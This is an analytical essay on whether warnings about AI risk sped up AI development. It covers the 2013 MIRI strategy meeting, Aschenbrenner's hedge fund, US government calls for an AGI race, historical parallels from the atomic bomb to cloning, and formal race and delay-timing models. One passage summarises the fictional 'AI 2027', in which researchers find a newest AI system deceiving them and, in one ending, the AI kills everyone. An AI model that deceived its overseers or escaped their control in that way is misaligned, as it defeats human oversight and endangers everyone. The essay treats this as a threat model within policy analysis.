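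Nobody at the meeting asked whether warning people about AI would speed up its development, though they came close several times. Muehlhauser wondered whether safety research could be done publicly, since people could use it to build AGI, "and somebody will do that". Amodei recalled Yudkowsky saying that even reforms to make science more honest might do harm, by advancing AI faster than safety. Karnofsky was more hopeful. He suspected that people become serious and cooperative once they recognise a technology as dangerous, and suggested looking for historical examples.

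They also disagreed about politicians. Karnofsky said it was not hard to win over powerful people by telling them that a technology had military implications and needed care. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could explain the danger of AI to a politician, but he thought that if well-known AI scientists together asked for AI to fight terrorists, they might get about $100 million. So in 2013 Yudkowsky already expected that governments would more easily pay for AI than understand why it was dangerous, which is a large part of Landau-Taylor's case. According to MIRI's summary of the meeting, Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was fairly easy to rally people behind safety, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard.

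The transcript supports Landau-Taylor's claim that the leaders knew about the problem, but they sound less indifferent to it than he remembers. The transcript doesn't show what they told him in private, and MIRI removed some content before publishing it.

Others in the movement had written about arms races by then. Shulman (2011), who worked at the institute that became MIRI, warned that a race might leave no room for caution. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented a formal model of such a race in the same month as the strategy meeting.

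*International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Tomasik, 2013) responds to a friend's worry that governments would start racing earlier if they took the idea of an AI race seriously. It quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed superhuman AI with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They agreed that the American military would not try to prevent its development, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

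Tomasik's gut feeling was that talking about it was still not too risky. Tomasik argued that films had already made superhuman AI familiar, so silence would hide little, and that officials could not work out how to verify a treaty without knowing what it covered. Tomasik also thought that governments that considered the problem decades early would have time to negotiate before anyone fell far behind. The essay was revised until 2016, so some of these arguments may be later than Landau-Taylor's conversation. The argument about time has held up least well, because most governments began to take AGI seriously only after ChatGPT was released, when the companies were already racing.

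### Where the essay overreaches

Many members of the movement avoided publicity, although Landau-Taylor writes as if it had campaigned in nearly the same way for over a decade. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the predominant view among people working on AI safety was that only research was useful for the moment and that even outreach to elites should wait. In a LessWrong discussion of Landau-Taylor's essay, one reader said that worries about military use had mostly kept the movement away from governments until two or three years earlier. Another wished the movement had never had those worries, because it might have tried something that worked better. Because the movement feared a race between countries, its main audience may have ended up being entrepreneurs, who then started a race between companies.

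The essay also omits the main reason campaigners give for wanting more time, which is to finish alignment research. That research can accumulate even while governments get worse. Another reader argued for involving the state, estimating that the world spent about $0.1 billion a year on AI safety and $200 billion on capabilities. A government that began to care about both could multiply the safety budget many times over, but could hardly do the same for capabilities. This is a fair point about what a government could do, but it gives no reason to expect officials to choose to do it.

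Landau-Taylor asks who has accelerated AI more than the people who fear it, and seems to think there is no good answer. Google, which published the transformer, and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, are both reasonable answers. He also says that the movement has caused exactly the fate it wanted to prevent, while insisting that there is no reason to think superintelligence is coming soon. If superintelligence is a long way off, the movement has caused an AI boom but not yet a catastrophe.

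### What moved investors

Musk is the best-documented case before ChatGPT of someone funding AI out of fear of it. He gave OpenAI about $38 million. Microsoft later invested far more, but it was worried about falling behind Google rather than about AI being dangerous. In a June 2019 email, made public through the US government's antitrust case against Google, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" on seeing how far ahead Google was in training large models. Nadella forwarded the email to Microsoft's finance chief to explain why he wanted to invest in OpenAI, and the company announced a $1 billion investment the next month.

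In May 2023, Nvidia's shares rose much more after a sales forecast than after a prominent warning about AI. On 24 May the company predicted quarterly sales of $11 billion, over 50% more than analysts expected, and the next day its shares rose 24%, adding about $184 billion to its value. On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Nvidia's shares rose about 3% that day, during a rally that the forecast had started. This comparison is rough and doesn't rule out a smaller or more gradual effect from the warning, because a single day's share price doesn't show a slow change in what investors believe is possible.

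### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner came closest to turning a warning directly into an investment. He had worked at the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grant-making foundation, and then on Sutskever and Leike's safety team at OpenAI, which dismissed him in April 2024. That June he published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay. According to Interactive Brokers' summary, its central argument is that AI could do the work of AI researchers by around 2027 and then start improving itself. Aschenbrenner warned that nobody yet knew how to control such a system and that Chinese spies could easily steal it. He also wanted America to build it first, and he expected companies to be planning trillion-dollar computing clusters by the end of the decade, so investors could use the essay to decide what to buy.

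Aschenbrenner read it that way himself and started a hedge fund with the same name. Its first backers were Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross (Roytburg, 2026). Gross was then at Safe Superintelligence. By October 2025 the fund had $1.5 billion (Goldman, 2025). It mostly bet on electricity and computing capacity, not on the companies that build AI models. Its largest disclosed holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells (Fortune, 2026).

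The fund reached $45 billion, and Aschenbrenner was borrowing three or four dollars for every dollar of capital. Then, in July 2026, traders grew nervous about how much companies were spending on AI without clear returns. Shares in memory-chip makers fell by about 30%, banks demanded more collateral, and Aschenbrenner had to sell most of his public shares to a rival fund, Citadel, at more than 10% below their market value. The fund still gained 88.5% over the nine months to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026).

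An essay about the power and danger of AI helped its author raise money from rich technologists, but the resulting fund contributed less to AI development than its size suggests. Much of its growth probably came from rising share prices rather than new investors. When a fund buys shares from another shareholder, the company that issued them receives none of the money, although a higher share price makes it cheaper for the company to raise money later. The fund's stake in Anthropic, worth at least $3.5 billion, is the part most likely to have paid for AI development directly.

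The prices rose largely because Microsoft, Google and others were buying chips and electricity for products they already sold or planned to sell. Aschenbrenner had predicted this demand, and his essay probably persuaded some people to invest sooner. But the fund nearly collapsed when investors doubted the profits. If their interest had depended on the warning, those doubts should have mattered much less.

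### What moved governments

Governments were competing over AI before the movement began to lobby them seriously. In July 2017 China announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, two months after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top Chinese Go player, Ke Jie. The movement had helped DeepMind get started, but AlphaGo was a demonstration of what AI could do, not a warning about its dangers. In March 2021 an American commission led by Eric Schmidt urged Congress to raise spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026, largely to stay ahead of China.

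In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further. MeriTalk reported that its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Landau-Taylor published his essay ten weeks later, so he did not foresee this recommendation, although it seems to match his prediction exactly.

Some people in the movement blamed themselves when a US government commission told Congress to acquire AGI. In the forum discussion *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* (2024), one participant, who had spent the day crying, wrote that "we contributed". Another thought it might have mattered more that Donald Trump's daughter Ivanka had shared "Situational Awareness" online. Those who blamed themselves had some reason to, because the movement had spent years arguing that AGI could be built.

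But the commission's stated reasons were about China. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the commission's report described the two countries as neck and neck in important technologies. *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes* reproduces a remark to Reuters by one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, that countries first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the American military, so it is hard to separate concern about China from the interests of industry. The commission gave no specific plan for investing the money, and Congress created no such programme over the following year.

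President Trump's November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission also called for an effort as urgent and ambitious as the Manhattan Project, but its goal was faster scientific discovery, not AGI. It told the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a system for AI-assisted research. The order justified the project by a race for technological dominance, and fear of losing control of AI was not among the reasons given. Industry had an obvious interest in the project, and a month later the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia.

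The best evidence for Landau-Taylor's mechanism comes from the vice-president, JD Vance. In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a fictional account of the next few years. In it, an American company automates AI research and China steals one of its models. Researchers then find signs that the newest system is deceiving them, and officials have to decide whether to slow down. In one ending they keep racing, and the AI kills everyone. Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might keep going and Americans could end up enslaved to AI it controlled.

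"AI 2027", a story by Kokotajlo and others, describes the danger of racing to build AI, but Vance was still worried about losing the race. He had that worry before the story came out. Two months earlier, he had told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

China, ChatGPT and a powerful industry would have given American officials reasons to support AI even if nobody had warned them about it. The warnings may have added the idea that whoever came first could stay ahead. In most industries a country that falls behind can catch up later, but an official who accepts Bostrom's argument that the first superhuman AI could give its owner a lasting advantage has much more reason to fear coming second. That belief may have intensified the race without bringing in much public money. Private companies, not military labs, were still building America's leading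 models in December 2026.

### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Some critics think the companies spread these warnings on purpose. They argue that people who believe AI could kill everyone will also believe it is good enough to run a business, and that talk of extinction distracts from plagiarism and water use. The most popular version of this argument is that the companies want governments to trust a few large labs and ban everyone else.

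Alexander replied in October 2026 that all these stories are false and that experts without a company to promote are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Bengio also began campaigning that year. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, isn't worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion. If the warnings were mainly salesmanship, one would expect them to come from LeCun rather than from Hinton and Bengio.

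Alexander also argues that the heads of the labs were giving exactly the same warnings before they had companies. His main example is Amodei, who took part in MIRI's 2013 strategy meeting when he was a biophysicist. The meeting's transcript is weaker evidence than Alexander suggests, because Amodei spent much of the day disagreeing with Yudkowsky about how dangerous AI would be. For instance, he doubted that an AI that understood people well would mistake smiling faces for happiness, and thought it should not be too hard to inspect what a question-answering system was planning. Still, he cared enough about the problem to spend a day on it when he had nothing to sell. The worries about an arms race in his 2017 interview with 80,000 Hours fit Alexander's claim better, although by then he worked for OpenAI.

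This is a strong case that the fear is sincere. But the fear could still be commercially useful, because people can profit from saying what they believe. Anthropic's 2023 pitch to investors, that the leading companies would soon be impossible to catch, rests on much the same view of AI as its warnings.

Incentives may also affect which remedies a sincere person prefers. Anthropic now has the leading public model, and it would lose much less from a slowdown that applied to every company than from slowing down alone. It might even keep its lead if everyone slowed down equally. Critics of Amodei's call for a slower pace can reasonably point this out, but the same remedy appeals to people with no lead to protect, such as Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned.

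## Has fear of a technology sped up its development before?

Fear of an enemy brought the atomic bomb forward by several years and made the American missile force much larger than it needed to be. It also probably helped persuade the Soviet Union to expand a biological weapons programme that it had just promised to give up. In each case the enemy was doing far less than people feared. Fear has held technologies back too, but only where nobody thought an enemy might develop them first.

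Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, has used the bomb and the missiles as a warning to people who worry about AI. In *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, he and a co-author caution officials against "suboptimal arming", the political scientist Charles Glaser's term for a military build-up that doesn't suit a country's real situation.

### Szilárd's attempts at secrecy

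Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, realised in 1933 that atoms might release their energy in a chain reaction. A neutron would break up one atom, releasing two more neutrons that would break up two more atoms. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. He also proposed in 1935, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, that physicists show dangerous results only to colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable and suspected he wanted to make money from it.

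Szilárd had not yet found an element that could sustain a chain reaction. At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that neutrons can split uranium, and Szilárd, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep any work on this quiet. Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought a chain reaction was unlikely and wanted to play it down, while Szilárd wanted to assume it would happen. In March 1939 their experiments showed that each split atom released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publishing.

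Within weeks Szilárd and his friends had won over leading British physicists, a rival group in Washington, the editor of the main American physics journal and Niels Bohr to the pact. They also needed Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, but it refused. Joliot believed in open science. His team doubted that everyone would keep to the pact and needed discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. They had also read a news release that wrongly said Americans had already announced the same result. On 22 April the team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split atom. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about it, and both governments began supporting uranium research.

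A second attempt to withhold fission research, in 1940, went better. Fermi's group had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a good material for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilárd asked him not to publish this, but agreed when a senior colleague asked too. German scientists then measured carbon's absorption incorrectly, gave up on carbon, and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. By that summer, American physicists were sending their uranium papers to a committee of their own before publication, with no government involvement.

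People worried about AI have often cited Szilárd as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and made it safer. Katja Grace checked the story in a study summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015). She concluded that his secrecy about nuclear research probably slowed the German bomb project, but that it may have made little difference because Germany fell far behind for other reasons.

### The letter to Roosevelt

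In August 1939 Szilárd took nearly the opposite approach and persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter telling President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* gives the usual account, in which the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Grace found that the letter led Roosevelt to set up a committee, but that the committee doesn't seem to have caused the later acceleration. The committee's first grant was $6,000, and Weart describes the committee as almost inactive.

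A calculation in England in the spring of 1940 mattered more. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out that a few kilograms of a rare form of uranium might make a bomb. A British committee reported in 1941 that such a weapon could be ready in time to affect the war. Roosevelt approved a serious programme that October.

*How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) attributes the Birmingham calculation to pure scientific curiosity. But Frisch and Peierls, who made the calculation, also warned the British government that Germany might be building an atomic bomb, and that the only effective defence would be to threaten to use one in return. So the fear behind Szilárd's letter helped start the programme, even if the letter itself achieved little.

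### What Germany was doing

The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable in 1940. Germans had discovered that uranium could be split, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. It had also captured a heavy water plant in Norway. When the Allies later damaged the plant, Germany quickly rebuilt it, according to HistoryNet.

In late 1943 the American army set up the Alsos mission to find out how far Germany had got towards an atomic bomb. Two Italian physicists told its officers that Germany would need at least a decade to build one, according to the Nuclear Museum. In November 1944 the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers in Strasbourg showing that German research was still at an early stage. By the end of the war the mission had collected about 400 secret reports and found no sign of even preliminary work on a bomb.

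Popp and colleagues argue that Germany never started a bomb programme, so it did not fail at one. Nobody in Germany produced anything like the Birmingham calculation, so officials had no basis for deciding to spend heavily. The German army gave up the uranium project in early 1942. Germany's whole wartime uranium effort cost an estimated 10 million marks, or $4 million at the prewar exchange rate, while the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion. Popp and colleagues think Germany might just have managed to build a few plutonium bombs if it had started a large programme by mid-1940.

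The Allies could have guessed some of this much earlier. German physicists published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, which suggested that they had time to spare. Peierls read the German journals in the first years of the war and concluded that there was no crash programme. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, noticed a German paper that appeared to show ignorance of a crucial point, though he warned that it might be a deception. These clues were not enough for a careful intelligence officer to rely on alone. But the scientists had joined out of fear of a German bomb, and few of them seem to have asked for better evidence that it existed.

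### Why the work continued

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb. In March 1944 he heard the project's commander, General Leslie Groves, say that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When it became clear late that year that Germany had no bomb, Rotblat asked to leave. Security officers accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. They dropped the accusation but forbade him to tell colleagues why he was going. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve and was apparently the only scientist to leave the project because Germany had no bomb.

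*Rotblat Account* lists the reasons Rotblat's colleagues gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists had no moral doubts and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

The programme had also grown too large to stop easily. About 125,000 people were working on it in mid-1944. Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first test. Szilárd, who had stayed, organised a petition in July 1945 asking that the bomb not be used until Japan had been offered terms and refused them. Seventy scientists signed it, but it did not affect the decision to use the bomb.

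Belfield has suggested that the scientists' fear brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. He thinks they were arguably right to start work on the bomb, given what they knew. But he argues that governments might have had a better chance of agreeing to control it if it had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953.

An estimate of roughly five to ten years seems reasonable, with a decade probably near the upper limit. In peacetime, few governments would have spent $2 billion on a weapon that might not work, but the Cold War would soon have given America another enemy. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, but it had help from spies and knew from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible, so it would have taken longer without the Manhattan Project.

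### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. Many American officials came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States, which they called the missile gap. They feared a surprise attack that would destroy America's bombers on the ground. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

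American agencies never agreed on how many Soviet missiles to expect. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records each agency's prediction from the year before.

| Forecast made in 1960 | Soviet missiles ready to fire, mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers. Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he understood only later that the Air Force and the CIA had been producing separate estimates. There was also evidence against a missile gap. In April 1960, a group of intelligence officers led by an army major concluded that the Soviets had only one working launch site, their test range.

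Satellite photographs settled most of the argument over the number of Soviet missile launchers. In June 1961 the official US estimate was still 50 to 100. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reproduces the September revision, which cut the estimate to 10 to 25. The Air Force disagreed and held to about 50. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, later gave the true number as four, all at one site. The United States had about forty.

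The Soviet Union had decided to deploy only a few of its first, cumbersome missiles while it developed a better one. The September estimate was 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and a later assessment published by the State Department put the number that October at 105 to 120. Even the lowest of the 1960 forecasts had been far too high.

The United States kept building its nuclear forces anyway. McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967) lists 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 656 submarine missile launchers and about 600 long-range bombers. He explained that planners had to assume the "worst plausible case". That year he also admitted that America's lead was larger than it had planned or needed.

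Belfield thinks it plausible that the scare brought long-range missiles forward by about five years. This claim is more convincing for the number of missiles than for the technology. America had made its first long-range missile a top priority in 1955 and tried to launch one in June 1957, two months before the Soviet Union succeeded. Without the scare, America would still have had such missiles by about 1960, but probably fewer.

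The build-up also helped create the competition that officials had imagined. In a March 1963 estimate published by the State Department, American analysts found no sign that the Soviets were trying to match American numbers, but judged them far from willing to accept being behind. By about 1970 the Soviets had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States.

Ellsberg recalled that clever people at RAND in those years worked seventy-hour weeks, believing they were saving the world. He and another young colleague didn't join its generous pension scheme because they doubted they would live to collect. Belfield has heard people who worry about AI say the same about their own pensions. A sincere and very able group can still share a mistaken premise, especially when secrecy keeps outsiders from checking it.

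### Soviet biological weapons

President Nixon ended America's biological weapons programme in November 1969 and had its stocks destroyed. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a convention banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. By some estimates the programme eventually employed about 60,000 people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

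Many people in the programme believed that the Americans were cheating too and that Nixon's announcement was a trick. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that he believed this until December 1991, when he toured the old American sites and found them abandoned or converted to other uses. He left the programme soon afterwards. The former US diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that US intelligence was partly to blame, because it used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme.

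The role of fear is harder to judge here than with the bomb. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. The convention provided no inspections, so a government could cheat whether it feared its rival or wanted an advantage. Soviet biologists also wanted money to catch up with Western genetics, and some told the leadership that the new methods had military uses. People who worked on the weapons had an obvious reason to say afterwards that they were only responding to a threat.

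Fear therefore probably sustained and enlarged an existing programme. The Soviet Union seems to have been almost alone in using genetic engineering to make weapons, such as bacteria that resist antibiotics. If it had ended its programme in 1972, that work might have happened decades later or not at all.

### Genetic engineering and cloning

American biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another in the early 1970s. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus, for example, might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. The following February about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and for some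 experiments researchers had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

Scientists generally observed the pause even though it was voluntary, but it lasted only about seven months. The American government made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, when the feared accidents didn't happen. The company Genentech was founded in 1976, and two years later its scientists and their partners had bacteria making human insulin. The rules delayed some researchers by a year or two, but a profitable industry still grew quickly.

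Governments have held back human reproductive cloning for much longer. Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people, and dozens of countries have since banned it. In 2018 Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method, and companies sell cloned pets, but nobody is known to have produced a cloned child. Many people find the idea repugnant, and the method often produces dead or unhealthy animals. Few people want a cloned child, so countries have given up very little by banning it.

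### What separates the two groups

| Technology | Feared rival | Military value | Commercial demand | Could others check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Germany | Very high | Little at first | Hardly, in wartime |
| Long-range missiles | Soviet Union | Very high | Little | Yes, once there were satellites |
| Soviet biological weapons | United States | Uncertain | None | No inspections |
| Genetic engineering | None at Asilomar | Set aside at Asilomar | High from 1976 | Partly, through grants and publications |
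| Human cloning | None | None | Small | Partly, since a birth is hard to hide |

The five examples can't show whether a feared rival or a possible military use matters more, because the two go together in every case. But genetic engineering comes close to a natural experiment, because the same methods led to both restraint and a weapons build-up in the same decade. Soviet biologists attended the Asilomar conference while their government was building laboratories to turn such methods into weapons. Berg and his colleagues had deliberately left weapons off the agenda, which made it easier to reach an agreement but limited that agreement to people who were not preparing for war.

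Commercial demand can't explain the weapons programmes, which governments paid for, but it helps explain why restraint on genetic engineering was brief while restraint on cloning has lasted.

Learning that a rival is behind does not always stop a weapons programme. Satellites disproved the missile gap before the United States had built most of its missiles, but the build-up went ahead. Rotblat's colleagues kept working on the atomic bomb even though they knew that Germany did not have one. Such information seems most useful before a programme has a large staff and powerful supporters. Satellites did help later, when they allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to monitor their 1972 agreement to limit missiles.

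Belfield chose these cases as warnings and doesn't claim that they are typical, so they don't show that feared rivals are usually imaginary. The historian Houghton describes a case of underestimating a real rival. American officials thought the Soviet Union could not build an atomic bomb before 1953, but it tested one in 1949.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Belfield's main fear is that people worried about AI will become convinced that an unsafe rival, most likely China, is about to build AGI, and will urge their own government to build it first. He wants strong evidence that the rival is racing before anyone supports this, and he reminds scientists that a crash programme can't succeed without them. He wrote this in 2022, two years before an American commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI.

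The comparison fits governments better than it fits the founding of the labs. Szilárd's generation feared a German bomb programme that didn't exist, whereas Musk and Altman feared Google, which was trying to build AGI.

Unlike the atomic bomb, AI also makes money. Belfield put the cost of an AGI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project at about $84 billion a year. Anthropic alone has disclosed commitments to spend a total of more than ten times that amount over several years, and it expects revenue from customers to cover them. Fear of Germany was the main reason for funding the bomb, but AI companies had other reasons to spend once chatbots and coding agents were selling.

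The danger is different too. Szilárd feared that Hitler would have the bomb, and an American bomb could at least have deterred him from using it. People in the AI safety movement mostly fear that nobody, not even the builders, will be able to control very advanced AI. If they are right, building it first offers much less protection than being first did in 1940, so the case for hurrying is weaker than it was for Szilárd.

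## Are an earlier arrival, a fiercer race and a different leader equally bad?

For people who fear losing control of AI, a fiercer race is probably the worst of the three, because it leaves the leading lab little time for safety work just as its models become dangerous. An earlier arrival does less harm if the time was lost years before models became dangerous, and some people would welcome it. A change of leader can be good or bad, and is the hardest of the three to judge.

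### Why competition makes labs less careful

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions slow a team down. Whether the AI is safe then depends only on the winner's precautions. It works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

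Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both know this, and e is 1. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.7, it would score 0.1. The weaker team could beat that with a safety level just under 0.4, and it would prefer an almost 40% chance of success to letting its rival win. So the stronger team has to cut its safety to 0.3, where its rival can't overtake it even by taking no precautions, and it wins with a 70% chance of disaster.

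If e were 0.5, the stronger team could keep its safety at 0.6. The weaker team would then be as willing to let its rival win as to gamble on a much less safe AI of its own. In general, when every team knows every team's capability, the winner's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

The model's formulas also give the average chance of disaster across all the capabilities the teams might have. These are the results when µ is 1.

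| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The danger is lowest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team has a reason to gamble if it knows it is weak, and to respond if it knows a rival is close. The 2022 rumours about Anthropic's unreleased chatbot gave other labs this kind of information.

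More enmity always increases the danger, and more teams usually do. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners (a high µ), because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. The first rival matters more than later ones. A team with no rivals has no reason to cut safety, so when enmity is high, going from one team to two raises the danger from zero to at least 50%, while adding three more teams raises it by at most 30 percentage points.

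These percentages are not forecasts. The model has no dates, so it can't be used to judge whether a fierce race in 2040 is better than a gentle one in 2030. It assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe if it is willing to fall behind, although nobody yet knows how to do that for a superhuman system. It also assumes that one team's safety research never helps another. Readers discussing the model in *AI arms race* on LessWrong added that a government might regulate the teams, and that some safety work makes an AI more effective. RLHF is an example of such work.

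In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) doubts that developers who fear extinction are in an ordinary arms race. In one of her examples, two players each decide whether to spend 1 unit building AI. If either builds, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which both lose 10 units. If there is no catastrophe and only one has built, the builder takes 10 units from the other. A player whose rival builds loses 6 units on average by building too and 10 by holding back. If the rival holds back, the player loses 1 unit on average by building and nothing by holding back.

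The best choice is therefore to do whatever the other player does. Two players who trust each other can both stop, but they will both build if each expects the other to. Altman's 2015 email to Musk assumed that nobody could stop AI, and in a game like this that belief can be enough to start a race neither player wanted.

### What is a year of delay worth?

Grace thinks even a year or two of delay would be valuable. Safety researchers and officials could get more done, relations between governments might improve, and public opinion can change quickly, as it did at the start of the pandemic in February 2020. A year's delay also gives the world eight billion more person-years, and only a tiny fraction would have to go into solving the problem.

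A delay also does harm if advanced AI would cure diseases. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that 170,000 people die every day. He considers only the interests of people already alive, who have about 40 years left on average, and supposes that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years. Building it would then increase their life expectancy even if it had a 96% chance of killing everyone. If success added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be about 33%.

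Bostrom's simplest formula for the best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln(p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

Here p is today's risk of disaster, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives an optimal wait of about eight months. If it starts at 20% and halves each year, the formula gives about two and a half years. If it starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives no wait.

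The formula probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It uses a 2.5% annual chance of death for everyone, but 170,000 deaths a day amount to about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Bostrom also deliberately leaves out future generations. Anyone who counts them will accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in the risk of extinction. Concern for the long-term future is common in the AI safety movement.

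In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing, and finds such a position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But people who think the risk is small, or who are old or ill, could reasonably see an earlier arrival as a benefit. They have much less reason to welcome a fiercer race, because it raises the risk they would be accepting.

### Would a delay only cause a bigger jump later?

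According to the overhang argument, slowing AI down leads to a sudden jump later. Suppose governments banned more capable models for five years while chips kept improving. When the ban ended, labs could immediately use far more computing power than before, and society might have to adjust to several years of progress in a few months.

Christiano made a version of this argument in defence of RLHF. He thought that if safety researchers had avoided the method, people would have underestimated language models for longer and then reacted more abruptly, with investment starting later but growing faster. He would rather the world reached transformative AI when training a model costs $10 billion than $1 billion, because lower spending leaves more room for a sudden increase. He expected such effects to cancel most of the benefit of holding RLHF back.

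*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the London AI safety company Conjecture, rejects this reasoning. It argues that anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe above 10% should see faster public progress towards AGI as "obviously bad" and demand much stronger evidence before making an exception.

The overhang argument has little historical support. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event stopped progress and a rapid catch-up followed. The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the war, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. After drivers began using jet engines in 1963, the record rose very quickly for two years, though it didn't quite return to its earlier trend.

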